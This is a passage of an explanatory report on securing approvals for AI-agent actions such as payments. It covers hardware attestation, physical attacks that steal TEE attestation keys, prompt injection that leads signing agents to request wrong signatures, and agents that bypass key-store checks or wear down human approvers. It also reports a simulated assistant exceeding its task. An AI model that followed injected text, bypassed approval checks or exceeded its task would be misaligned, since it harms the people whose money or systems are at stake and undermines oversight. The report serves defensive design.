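Drake's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard and may never become one. No IETF working group has adopted it, and this version, dated 27 October 2026, expires on 30 April 2027. Drake's company, 1id.com, has enrolled agents at all five tiers in a beta service, though it has tried the latest method of enrolling TPMs on only four chips.

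### What physical attacks do to AL3

AL3 depends on the attestation that a server's processor produces. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks on that attestation. In each, the attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the server's processor and its memory.

Server processors encrypt the memory that a TEE uses, which is meant to stop anyone reading the wires from learning anything useful. Intel gave up some of this protection to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the encryption became deterministic, so the same data at the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can then recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and can work out a cryptographic key by watching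 a calculation that uses it. The newer design also dropped the protection against someone putting back old encrypted data.

| Attack | Target | Access | Cost and time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | The server's motherboard | Under $50 | Read and changed protected memory on Intel; falsified attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | The server's memory connection | About $1,000 | Intel attestation keys |
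| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | The server's memory connection and control of its operating system | Under $1,000; three minutes | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

The DDR4 costs come from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. The three-minute figure comes from a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, describes the required motherboard access as "limited".

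The low prices matter because earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and companies that relied on server TEEs had argued that only well-equipped laboratories could attack this hardware. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. On the price scale ENISA uses for smart cards, the lower price moves the equipment from "specialised" to "standard".

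A stolen attestation key causes damage beyond the server it came from. Chuang and colleagues took an Intel key from a fully trusted, up-to-date machine and used it to sign false attestations for software running with no protection. The WireTap researchers likewise warned that any hacker could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

An attacker could therefore buy the same type of server as the one running the manufacturer's agent, extract its attestation key at home and use it to pass off an altered copy of the agent as genuine, without entering the data centre. If they could also get that copy to request the agent's key, a key service that checked only the signature and the measurement would release the key. A dishonest cloud company could similarly charge for AL3 while running its customers' agents without protection. Chuang and colleagues showed that this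 also works for NVIDIA's protected graphics processors, by presenting an attestation from a different computer as their own.

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on scope. Intel also told the researchers that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable if the server is in a guarded building whose operator the customer trusts, but much less reasonable for services that use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator.

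Some services have responded by checking where the server is, or by accepting only particular processors they know are in secure buildings. With such a check, AL3 can still stop an intruder who has altered the agent's software but has no physical access. The customer then depends on the data centre's physical security as well as on the processor.

Physical locks don't stop an attack that needs only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on EPYC Milan, a generation of AMD server processors. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor inside the chip and extracted the root secret behind the key that signs its attestations. Ganesan's exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover this attack, so a service that awards AL3 should check the processor generation.

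That check may be difficult for the bank. In Ganesan's design, a verifier turns the evidence from each platform into a single level so that services don't have to understand every manufacturer's format. Sending only the level also makes it harder for services to track a device. But a bank that requires "at least AL2" because it fears physical attacks would also accept an AL3 server, which may be easier to attack physically than many of the chips at AL2. The bank could instead list the hardware it accepts, or rely on the verifier to stop awarding AL3 to processors with known flaws.

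### A draft that grades the approver's key

The draft *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) defines a signed record that an enrolled approver key was used to approve one exact action, and sorts approver keys into three classes. Class A is for keys in a security key or a phone's or laptop's built-in authenticator. The device must check a fingerprint, face or PIN for each approval. Class B is for software keys. In class C, the company that runs the approval service holds the key and signs on the approver's behalf.

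Schrock's classes depend on who holds the key and how they use it, and don't grade resistance to physical attack. A YubiKey certified at L2 and a smart card certified at L3+ would both be in class A. A key that an app keeps in a phone's secure enclave is in class B, alongside keys in ordinary software, even though the enclave makes it much harder for malware to copy. Unlike the FIDO levels, the classes distinguish signatures that approvers make themselves from those that someone else makes for them.

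This distinction matters if the company and the approval service later disagree about a payment. With a class C key, the service could have signed without asking the manager, so its record doesn't prove that the manager approved the payment. A class A key prevents this, but only if the service can't enrol a false key in the manager's name. Schrock therefore requires the company itself to sign the directory of approvers' keys, or to countersign each new entry.

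The agent's identity is optional in this design. If the record names an agent, Schrock treats the name as a claim for another system to check. The bank could use Ganesan's levels for the agent's key and Schrock's classes for the manager's key. Schrock's document is also an individual Internet-Draft, dated August 2026, and Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, is developing the system it describes.

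### What companies already sell

The products that companies have announced mostly protect the approver's key, which neither Ganesan's levels nor Drake's tiers grade.

In the system from IBM, Auth0 and Yubico, a person must approve actions such as transfers above a set amount, payments to new business partners and code releases to critical systems. The request reaches the approver through a channel separate from the agent's session. Kaul and Yubico write that tapping the YubiKey ensures nobody can manipulate the approval remotely, but that claim is too strong for a key without a screen.

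In March 2026, Yubico also announced an integration with Delinea, a company that manages access to sensitive systems. *Yubico & Delinea link AI actions to human approval* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a person must sign a "Role Delegation Token" with a YubiKey before an agent can take certain actions, such as deploying new code or changing the settings of an important system. Delinea's software then enforces the decision and records who approved it. Albert Biketi, Yubico's head of product and technology, said both parts are necessary because hardware attestation without enforcement is "a signature with no enforcement point". The bank in the $50,000 example is its own enforcement point, because it holds the money until the signature arrives. A company whose agent already has the password to a database needs something like Delinea's software between the agent and the database.

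Other makers are adding a check of the user's identity or a better display. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that Token introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents in October. Ledger's Agent Intents shows the proposed action on the hardware wallet's own screen.

These products use different formats, so a bank that wanted to accept approvals from all of them would have to support each one separately. The FIDO Alliance began work on common specifications in April 2026. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its new group on agent authentication, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists three aims, none of which is to rank the hardware that agents run on: letting people give agents instructions that a service can verify, letting agents sign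 in without holding their users' credentials, and keeping agents' payments within limits that users set.

The specifications are still in development. In *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, September 2026), Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, urged the industry to establish them.

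## What can go wrong when the hardware works?

Even if the finance manager's device never leaks its key, the bank can still pay the wrong person. The agent may request a signature for a false payment, or the manager may approve one out of habit or under threat. A thief may enrol a different device in the manager's name. The bank's software may also do something other than what the manager approved. A better chip prevents none of these failures, so companies need other protections, such as limits, delays and second approvers, all of which have drawbacks.

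### A legitimate caller with the wrong request

A confused deputy is a program that a less trusted party tricks into misusing its authority. A key store that signs for an AI agent can easily become one. It can check that a request comes from the agent, but not whether the agent is following instructions from its owner or from text hidden in an invoice.

In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) measured how much a hardware key store helps. They gave signing tasks to three language models that often follow injected instructions, and hid attacks in the material the models read. The attacks succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials at baseline and in none with the researchers' full set of checks. They left a fourth model out of the total because it resisted almost every attack unaided.

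The 18.1% combines two set-ups. In 36 trials the attacker tried to steal the private key, which the baseline system kept in an ordinary file, and 8 attempts succeeded. Moving the key into the key store stopped this kind of theft because there was no longer a file to read. In the other 108 trials the attacker tried to get a signature on the wrong document. The baseline for these trials already had the key store, with only the extra checks switched off, and 18 attempts still succeeded, so the key store prevented theft of the key but not its misuse. The trials used a software imitation of an HSM, which matters little for this result because the checks run outside the chip.

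The most important check compares hashes. Before the agent reads anything from outside, its operator calculates the hash of the document D that the agent is supposed to have signed, and registers it:

c = H(D)

When the agent later requests a signature on a document D′, the system passes the request to the key store only if the document's hash, H(D′), equals the registered hash c. The agent can't use the tool that registers hashes, so injected text can't lead it to change c. The check requires no judgement about what the agent meant to do.

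Sambrook and Sovio suggest using the same method for payments by committing the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice. That works for rent, but a company often learns the amount from the invoice itself. The manufacturer could more easily register its suppliers' account numbers in advance, with a monthly limit for each. Somebody would then have to maintain the list and check every new supplier or changed account by another route.

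Sometimes the operator can't commit to anything in advance, for example when asking an agent to go through an inbox and sign whatever needs signing. Sambrook and Sovio also had a language model judge whether each request fitted the operator's instructions, but found that an attacker could mislead it. Their system therefore asks a person to decide whenever no hash is registered. No attack succeeded in their tests of this fallback either, but nobody was there to answer, and the system refused each request when the time ran out. The tests show that the system waits for a person, but they didn't measure how well that person would decide.

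An agent that can run commands may also bypass the checks by getting its signature through an ordinary program on the same computer, if that program can use the key. Sambrook and Sovio therefore recommend separate keys for people and agents. Their full set of checks took about 1.4 seconds per signature with a TPM, which hardly matters for a payment. The interruptions are a bigger problem, and their prototype doesn't limit how many requests it sends to a person.

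### How often people approve bad requests

Three studies tested how well people spot requests they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers of a coding agent saw a clearly dangerous command in place of one ordinary request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes exceeded its task, for example by adding travel insurance nobody had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions.

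| Study | Approvers | What they saw | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | An ordinary permission prompt | 86% |
| Yan | 34 people from outside the software industry | A prompt for every action | 40% |
| Yan | 35 people from outside the software industry | Prompts only where their own rules required one | 67% of those shown |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | A short description of the action | 55% |
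| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | The user's instructions, the steps so far and their combined effect | 24% |

The rates vary partly because the tasks differed. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Some of the extra actions in Yan's study were mild enough that people may have welcomed them. Anthropic was also explaining why it had replaced most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Even so, a bank would not want to rely on any of these groups to stop a false $50,000 payment.

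Going by Anthropic's figures, people also seem to get worse with repetition. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In normal use, people approve 97% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to pay more attention when the questions are occasional and concern something they care about.

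Other users switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that showed a command without explaining what it would do contributed to 31. Some reports involved both.

Asking less often is not enough. Some of Yan's participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 for people who were asked to approve every action, but they approved more of the bad requests they saw. Yan's study can't show why. If the manufacturer wants to block a kind of action, it should set the rule to "never" where it can.

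Giving approvers better information helps more. In Hossain and colleagues' study, most of the improvement came from showing them the exact details of the action, the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps. Summarising the combined effect may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. With the fuller display, people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. At that rate, 40 supplier payments would take about 22 minutes to review instead of 11.

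A second approver can catch what the first one misses. If each approves 24% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, both approve about 6% (0.24²). But if each approves 86%, both still approve about 74%. A second approver therefore helps much more when both people read carefully. Their mistakes may not be independent, as when all of Bybit's signers relied on the same false page. The company also pays for two people's time, and each payment waits for the slower of them.

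Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises companies to ask people only about risky actions and to block an action if nobody responds in time. It recommends using fixed rules to decide which actions are risky, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead a language model that sorts the requests. A company can also limit how many requests an agent may send. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that such limits only partly stopped an agent from wearing down its approver, though the approvers in the study were simulated.

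### Enrolling the wrong device

An attacker doesn't need the manager's device if the bank will accept another one in the manager's name. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) warned in May that criminals had persuaded support staff to reset login protections or enrol the criminals' own devices. Attestation would not stop such an enrolment if the attacker used a genuine device of an accepted model.

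Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) recommends much stricter checks when the risk is high. The caller holds a government identity document beside their face on a live video call, and their known manager approves the request through a separate channel. For a password reset, support staff must also call the person back on a number already on file. Staff should not accept an employee number or a manager's name as proof, because these attackers may already have these details from earlier thefts. An honest employee who loses a device late at night may therefore have to wait until the next day.

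Even official rules can let someone enrol a strong device through a weak login. NIST ranks logins at three authentication assurance levels, with 3 the highest. NIST requires a person who adds a device to log in at level

r = min(a, n)

where a is the highest level the account can already use and n is the highest level at which the person will use the new device. If the finance manager's account has only a password, which is level 1, then adding a level 3 device requires min(1, 3) = 1. Someone who has stolen the password can therefore enrol their own hardware key.

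*On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance* (2025) proposes three ways to close this gap. The service could require a login at the new device's level, treat the new device as no stronger than the login used to add it, or check the person's identity again. Once the manager has a level 3 device, NIST requires a level 3 login to add another, so the bank should be most careful when adding the first. NIST also requires the service to notify the account's owner separately whenever somebody adds a device, but this only helps if the owner notices the message and acts on it.

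Account recovery can undo the protection that the hardware provides. Under NIST's rules, a service can restore many level 3 accounts by the methods it uses for level 2. It must compare the person's face, fingerprint or other biometric with one it collected in person only if it checked the owner's identity at the highest level. A bank that requires a secure element for large payments should therefore review what it asks of anyone who says they have lost theirs.

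The simplest precaution is to enrol a spare device at the start and lock it away, so that losing one device doesn't require recovery, though the company then has two devices to buy and guard. The bank can also set a low payment limit on any replacement for its first few days while the bank notifies the company's other contacts. If the company loses both devices, its suppliers may have to wait for large payments.

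Cancelling a device should be much easier than adding one. NIST lets people report a loss with a single factor, such as a password, and notes that leaving a compromised device active is usually worse than cancelling one by mistake.

### Threats and borrowed devices

Robbers can force someone to approve a payment without attacking the device. *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that violent thefts had cost holders $30 million so far in 2026. *Crypto holders becoming targets for kidnappers* (Moyo, 2026) puts the total for all of 2025 at $58 million. Moyo explains that holders attract such attacks because they can transfer their wealth almost instantly and irreversibly, often from a phone or hardware wallet.

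When a robber forces a device's owner to make a payment, the secure element, fingerprint check and trusted display all work normally. The display shows the robber's account correctly, and the owner approves the payment anyway.

The best protection is to prevent one frightened person from releasing much money quickly. Suppose the bank holds every payment above $20,000 for 24 hours and requires a second approver at another site. Robbers would then have to control two people and keep both from raising the alarm for a day. This works only if the manager acting alone can't remove the delay or the second approver, because robbers could demand that first. Legitimate urgent payments will also have to wait, and robbers may threaten the second approver too.

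People also hand over devices voluntarily, often because nobody has arranged cover for a holiday. The company can enrol a deputy with a separate device, a lower limit and an end date. This adds another device to manage and another person who can approve payments, but the company's records show who approved each payment. A key that accepts only a fingerprint is also harder to lend casually than one that accepts a PIN.

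### When the action differs from the approval

The manager can approve the right action and still get a different one. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes coding-agent tools that can carry out a broader or later action than the one a person approved, even when no attacker is involved. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents. They could test whether an action could change after approval in eight of them, and found that it could in four. They also concluded that none of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

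The weakness is often in what the system stores. If it records only that a person approved a tool or a session, a later action may be able to reuse that approval. A safer system has the device sign the exact action, stores it, and carries out the stored copy once. European payment rules already require something similar for remote payments, where the approval code must depend on the amount and payee shown to the payer and becomes invalid if either changes.

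In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, approval on a second device did no measurably better than a confirmation from trusted software on the agent's own host. Whether the approver saw the real action or the agent's description of it mattered much more. The approvers were simulations and language models, not people, and a host confirmation protects much less if an attacker controls the host. Still, the result is a reason to fix what devices sign before buying better ones.

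Exact approval slows legitimate changes. If a supplier corrects an invoice by $10 after the manager has signed, the manager has to sign again. Many such corrections would add to the approval fatigue that makes people careless.

A signed record can't stop the bank from paying the wrong account, but it helps to settle the dispute afterwards. If the bank sent $50,000 to one account and can produce only a signature for a payment to another, the manufacturer has strong evidence that the bank made the mistake. The manufacturer has to keep its own copy of the record to be sure of having that evidence. Whether the manager saw the correct details depends on the display, so the signature doesn't prove it.

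An approval rule also does nothing about payments that it doesn't cover. If the bank requires a signature only for payments of $20,000 or more, a misled agent could send the $50,000 as three payments of about $16,667. The bank can prevent this by adding up recent payments. If P is the total paid without approval in the past week and x is the new payment, the bank asks for approval whenever

P + x ≥ $20,000

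A running total will sometimes hold up ordinary small payments, especially at the end of the month, when many invoices fall due together.

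## Which tier does an action need?

A $20,000 threshold determines when the bank asks for a signature, but not what kind of device should produce it. Many companies want these signatures because AI agents prepare their payments. An agent is software, so it can't steal the finance manager's security key, open the case or aim a laser at the chip. Why should the key's manufacturer pay for a chip that withstands laboratory attacks?

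### What stops software

This objection would be mostly right if malware and misled agents were the only attackers. Above L2, the FIDO Alliance's levels mainly add resistance to someone who has the device, so replacing a screenless L2 key with a screenless L3+ key would not help against malware that changes the payee on the laptop.

To resist software attacks, the device needs isolation that keeps malware from copying the key, a button malware can't press and a display malware can't alter. The manufacturer should pay for these before paying for a tougher chip.

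A higher level can still help a little, because the laboratories that attack L3 devices might notice an error like the one in Samsung's TEE. But they can miss such errors, as they did with the TPM chip in TPM-FAIL.

### Who else could hold the device

The objection fails if anyone other than the agent wants the signature. The manager's key can release $50,000, and a thief doesn't care whether an agent or a person prepared the payment. A colleague, a cleaner, a repair shop or a dishonest reseller may handle the device, and a criminal who works through software can pay one of them for access to it. For example, a criminal whose malware has recorded the manager's PIN needs only the device, and might offer an employee a few thousand dollars to borrow it over lunch.

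A better chip does not help in that last case, because the accomplice can use the PIN. It helps when the accomplice has the device but not the PIN, or wants to copy the key and put the device back.

Physical attacks also don't always need a laboratory. Researchers extracted the secrets from AMD's firmware TPM with less than $200 of equipment, and got into one phone in 45 seconds with a USB cable. Many companies that will never face a laboratory attack should still expect a thief who can follow published instructions. Whether a company needs physical resistance depends largely on who can reach its devices and for how long. A key kept in a locked office needs less of it than one carried in a manager's bag.

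### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants money has to recover the cost of the attack. Let I be the one-time cost of developing it, E the cost of using it on each device, V the gain from each device and n the number of devices. The attack pays when

nV > I + nE

Dividing both sides by n gives V > E + I/n. As the number of victims grows, each one's share of the development cost shrinks towards zero, but E stays the same. If E is larger than V, the attack loses money no matter how many victims there are.

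I and E correspond roughly to the identification and exploitation phases that laboratories score, but are measured in dollars instead of points. The numbers in this table are invented and are based on a typical approval key being worth $10,000 to a criminal.

| Attack | I | E | One target | A thousand targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing, opening and returning each device | $300,000 | $15,000 | Gains $10,000, costs $315,000 | Gains $10 million, costs $15.3 million |
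| The same physical attack after somebody publishes it | $15,000 | $15,000 | Gains $10,000, costs $30,000 | Gains $10 million, costs about $15 million |
| Exploiting a flaw that all devices share, without touching them | $300,000 | $100 | Gains $10,000, costs $300,100 | Gains $10 million, costs $400,000 |

The physical attack loses money at any scale because each device costs more to attack than it yields. If code can exploit a shared flaw remotely, the development cost is the same, but the attack breaks even at about 30 devices and makes $9.6 million from a thousand. The chip may have the same certificate in both cases. ROCA was a shared flaw that could be exploited remotely, because an attacker needed only the public keys.

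The finance manager's key is worth $50,000 to an attacker, more than the typical key. The unpublished physical attack would still lose the attacker $265,000, but the published version would cost $30,000 and make a profit of $20,000. A device that was good enough when the company bought it can therefore become inadequate once someone presents an attack at a conference.

The bank can change the other numbers too. A daily limit of $10,000 on the manager's key reduces V and makes the published attack unprofitable again, as long as the bank notices the fraud within a day or two. Holding payments for 24 hours reduces the attacker's chance of success, p. The expected gain per device is pV, so if p is one half, an attacker who spends $30,000 to attack the $50,000 key can expect to gain only $25,000.

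Attackers will also compare the costs of different attacks. If a criminal can persuade the bank's support staff to enrol a new device for a few hundred dollars' worth of effort, it makes no difference whether extracting the old key costs $30,000 or $3 million. Once extracting the key costs more than the cheapest other attack, the manufacturer gains nothing by strengthening the chip further.

The formula works less well for attackers who don't need a profit. A government or a competitor may spend far more to get a key than it could earn by using the key.

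### The US login standard

Official rules differ in how much resistance to physical attack they require. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require two factors, such as a device and a PIN, for level 3, the highest login level. The device must also resist phishing and keep its private key from leaving the hardware. This rules out synced passkeys but allows secure elements, TPMs and TEEs.

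NIST's authenticator assurance level 3 requires protection against phishing and software attacks, but its physical requirements are modest. The device needs only FIPS 140 level 1, which requires no more than production-grade components. NIST recommends, but does not require, independently tested devices (for example, with FIPS 140 level 3 physical security) and hardware that resists relevant side-channel attacks. Buyers who want protection against a skilled thief therefore need to choose a device that provides it.

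The person must also respond explicitly to each login request. A face scan alone may not be enough, because a phone's camera can capture its owner's face while they are doing something else. When the scan isn't enough, the owner must also tap a button.

A level 3 login, however, opens a session without approving any particular action in it. The session may last up to 12 hours, although NIST recommends ending it after 15 minutes without activity. An agent working in the manager's session could request dozens of payments without another touch of the device. A bank that requires level 3 therefore still needs a separate signature for each large payment.

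### The EU identity wallet

European rules for digital identity require much more physical resistance. EU member states are introducing wallets, apps that let people prove who they are online and in person. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2981* (2024) requires a tamper-resistant device for the wallet's keys, and the device's operations must withstand attackers with high attack potential.

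If the wallet's provider supplies the device, evaluators must test it at AVA_VAN.5. They may use a lower level only if the provider can show that the program using the device compensates for the lower level. If the device is a chip inside the user's phone, the wallet has to check each phone, for example by having the chip prove that it holds a secret found only in certified chips.

This strictness makes sense under the cost model. A thief with access to a wallet key could impersonate its owner to many services, so no single bank's payment limit caps what the thief could gain.

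But many phones can't meet the requirement. According to Ubiqu's *Build or buy the wallet?*, Germany will launch its wallet with the keys in a cloud HSM because most smartphones lack the necessary key storage, and suitable secure elements won't be widespread for at least five years. Ubiqu has a commercial interest in remote keys, but Fraunhofer AISEC, a research institute that worked on the German project, also lists compatibility with existing smartphones as a feature of the chosen design (*Identify yourself digitally, easily and securely with your smartphone*).

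Some phones have a good enough secure element, but the phone maker controls it. A member state would need an agreement with the manufacturer to use it, according to slides by Bernabeu for GlobalPlatform. The European Commission recognised this problem in 2024 and asked member states to agree on a plan for access. Italy's *Wallet Solution Requirements* permits the phone's own hardware, an external smart card, a remote HSM or a combination.

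A remote HSM protects the key from anyone who steals the phone and opens it. But the phone still has to tell the HSM when to sign, which creates new weaknesses. Vidua's *Adoption of the first 5 Implementing Acts* (2024) picks out two threats from the EU's risk register. An attacker could use the keys without a genuine instruction from the user, or intercept the user's login data and reuse it. Slides by Verheul add that PIN data can leak on the way to the HSM, and that even special HSM firmware doesn't stop users from later denying that they gave an instruction.

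Moving the keys also changes n. A thief who opens a phone gets one person's key, but a dishonest operator or an intruder who can command the HSM may be able to sign for a large part of the population. The HSM's tamper protection does little to prevent this.

Remote keys also need a connection. GlobalPlatform's *Securing the European Digital Identity Wallets* (2025) argues for secure elements in phones partly because they work offline, for example when someone shows an identity document where there is no signal. GlobalPlatform writes the standards for secure elements, so it has a stake in their adoption, but an offline phone still can't get a signature from a remote HSM.

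### The EU payment rule

EU payment law regulates what the payer approves and specifies very little about the chip. For remote payments, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking", which ties each approval code to one amount and one payee. Article 5, which the UK retains in its own law under the heading *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, also requires the bank to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information the payer sees.

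The regulation is designed not to require a particular technology. It accepts one-time passwords as well as digital signatures. A phone with a TEE and a well-protected display could comply, while an L3+ security key with no screen would need something else to show the payment securely.

Batch payments get weaker protection. The code for a batch has to cover the total amount and the list of payees, but Article 5 doesn't mention each payee's share. Suppose the manager approves $40,000 for Northfield Supplies and $10,000 for another supplier. A bank that did only the minimum might accept the same code after malware had swapped the two amounts. The bank can prevent this by having the device sign the full list of payees and amounts.

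National authorities may exempt business-only payment systems from the rule if those systems are as secure as the law intends. The manufacturer should therefore ask its bank what the signature covers, even if the bank complies with the law.

The EU is replacing its payment rules, but the new ones are not yet law. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted them on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, and that Parliament must still give them a second reading. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the new regulation will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication. In *Impact of PSD3* (April 2026), Clifford Chance expected publication by early summer 2026 and application in the first half of 2028. Because publication has been delayed, the second half of 2028 now looks more likely.

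### What a higher tier costs

A key in a phone's TEE costs nothing extra if the approver already has the phone. With separate devices, the company has to buy one for each approver, plus a spare. If a certified device cost $50, a company with 100 approvers would pay $10,000. That expense is reasonable for people who can release large payments, but hard to justify for people who only approve calendar changes.

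Requiring a certified chip inside the phone may cost more, because some approvers would need a new phone. A bank that requires the chip will have to turn away customers whose phones lack it or send them a separate device.

Losing a device is also more serious when its key can't leave the hardware, because nobody can restore the key from a backup. NIST advises services to encourage people to keep at least two ways of logging in. Forgetting the PIN can have the same effect as losing the device, since NIST requires the device to disable itself after at most ten wrong attempts in a row. Each replacement must be enrolled, which gives criminals another chance to enrol their own device.

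Updates tend to be slow or impossible. CEN-CENELEC notes that issuers usually replace a smart card instead of updating its software, although a secure element inside a larger device may get updates automatically. Replacing cards is manageable for a company with 100 approvers, but very difficult for a country.

Certification can add to the delay. The European Commission warns in its rules for identity wallets that cancelling a certificate might mean revoking every wallet in use, and says that certification bodies should consider cancellation only if an unrepaired flaw is likely to affect reliability significantly. This is sensible because millions of people could otherwise lose their digital identity overnight, but it means a certified wallet may stay in use for some time after researchers find a flaw in it.

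### Four actions

The right tier depends on what an attacker could gain, who could reach the device and whether anyone could undo the damage. CEN-CENELEC proposes a similar approach in a preliminary risk table for secure-element applications, which rates risk by the attacker's strength and the severity of the harm. Harm ranges from limited losses that ordinary measures can repair to threats to people's safety that may be irreversible. The most severe harm gets the highest risk rating even if the attacker's strength is only moderate.

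| Action | What an attacker gains | Suitable approval | Value of a stronger chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a calendar | Information | One read-only permission with an end date, given with any passkey | Almost none |
| A $50 purchase | $50, or more by repeating it | A key in the phone's TEE, with a monthly limit | Very little |
| The $50,000 payment | $50,000 | An isolated key and a trusted display, with a second approver | High if a thief or insider could take the device |
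| A software release to production | Possibly access to every customer's systems | Two people with separate L3 or L3+ devices | High |

**Reading a calendar.** An agent may read a calendar many times a day, and asking for a signature each time would teach the owner to approve without looking. The owner can instead grant read-only access once and renew it every few months. The owner's login matters more here than any approval device. US federal agencies must require at least level 2 logins wherever they make personal information available online, and NIST allows synced passkeys at level 2 but not at level 3.

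Calendars can be sensitive. The finance manager's might show when the manager will be travelling with the security key and in which hotel. Hiding the details of private appointments from the agent would prevent it from passing them on if it were misled. A stronger chip in the approval device would not help, because the agent already has permission to read the calendar.

**A $50 purchase.** Lowering the monthly limit protects the buyer better than a higher tier does. No one will open a chip to steal $50, and in the invented example even the remote attack, at $100 per device, would lose money. If the thief could repeat the purchase up to a monthly limit of $200, the attack would gain $100 per device and need more than 3,000 victims to make a profit.

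A software key would still be a poor choice, because most phones already have a TEE. The buyer could require a fingerprint for each purchase or let the agent spend up to the limit without asking. European law somewhat restricts the second option. The European Commission's payment regulation lets banks skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, subject to further limits on repeated payments. A $50 payment is above that threshold, but a bank may still skip strong authentication if its fraud checks rate the payment as low-risk.

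For the $50,000 payment, suppose the manufacturer can afford either an L2 device with a trusted display or an L3+ device without a screen. It should normally choose the one with the display. Malware can reach the laptop from anywhere, whereas a thief has to come to the office. The bank can also revoke a stolen device if the manager reports it quickly.

The manufacturer should instead look for a device with both a trusted display and tested physical resistance if the manager travels often, shares an office with people the company doesn't fully trust, or can release several payments before anyone reviews them. It should also replace any model for which somebody has published a practical attack.

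One signature on **a release to production** can have the same effect as thousands of separate attacks. If the manufacturer sold software to other companies, an attacker who got one malicious version approved could reach every customer who installed it. If that access were worth $1 million, the unpublished physical attack in the example would make the attacker $685,000 from a single device. Laboratory-grade protection is therefore easier to justify for the key that approves releases than for the finance manager's.

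The FIDO Alliance's advice is consistent with this but doesn't determine which level an action needs. It suggests L2 for higher-risk workplace logins, L3 for "sensitive applications" and L3+ for "regulated, high-assurance, and sensitive use cases". A company whose software controls machinery or medical equipment should choose L3+, while one updating an internal lunch menu could reasonably use L2.

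The approvers cannot use any chip to determine whether the code is safe, so the company can also release each version to 1% of customers first. This limits what an attacker gains before somebody notices.

Requiring two people will sometimes delay an urgent repair. If a release fails while both approvers are asleep, the automated system could restore the previous version, which both have already signed. The company should allow this only for the version approved just before the failed release, because an attacker could otherwise use it to bring back an old flaw.
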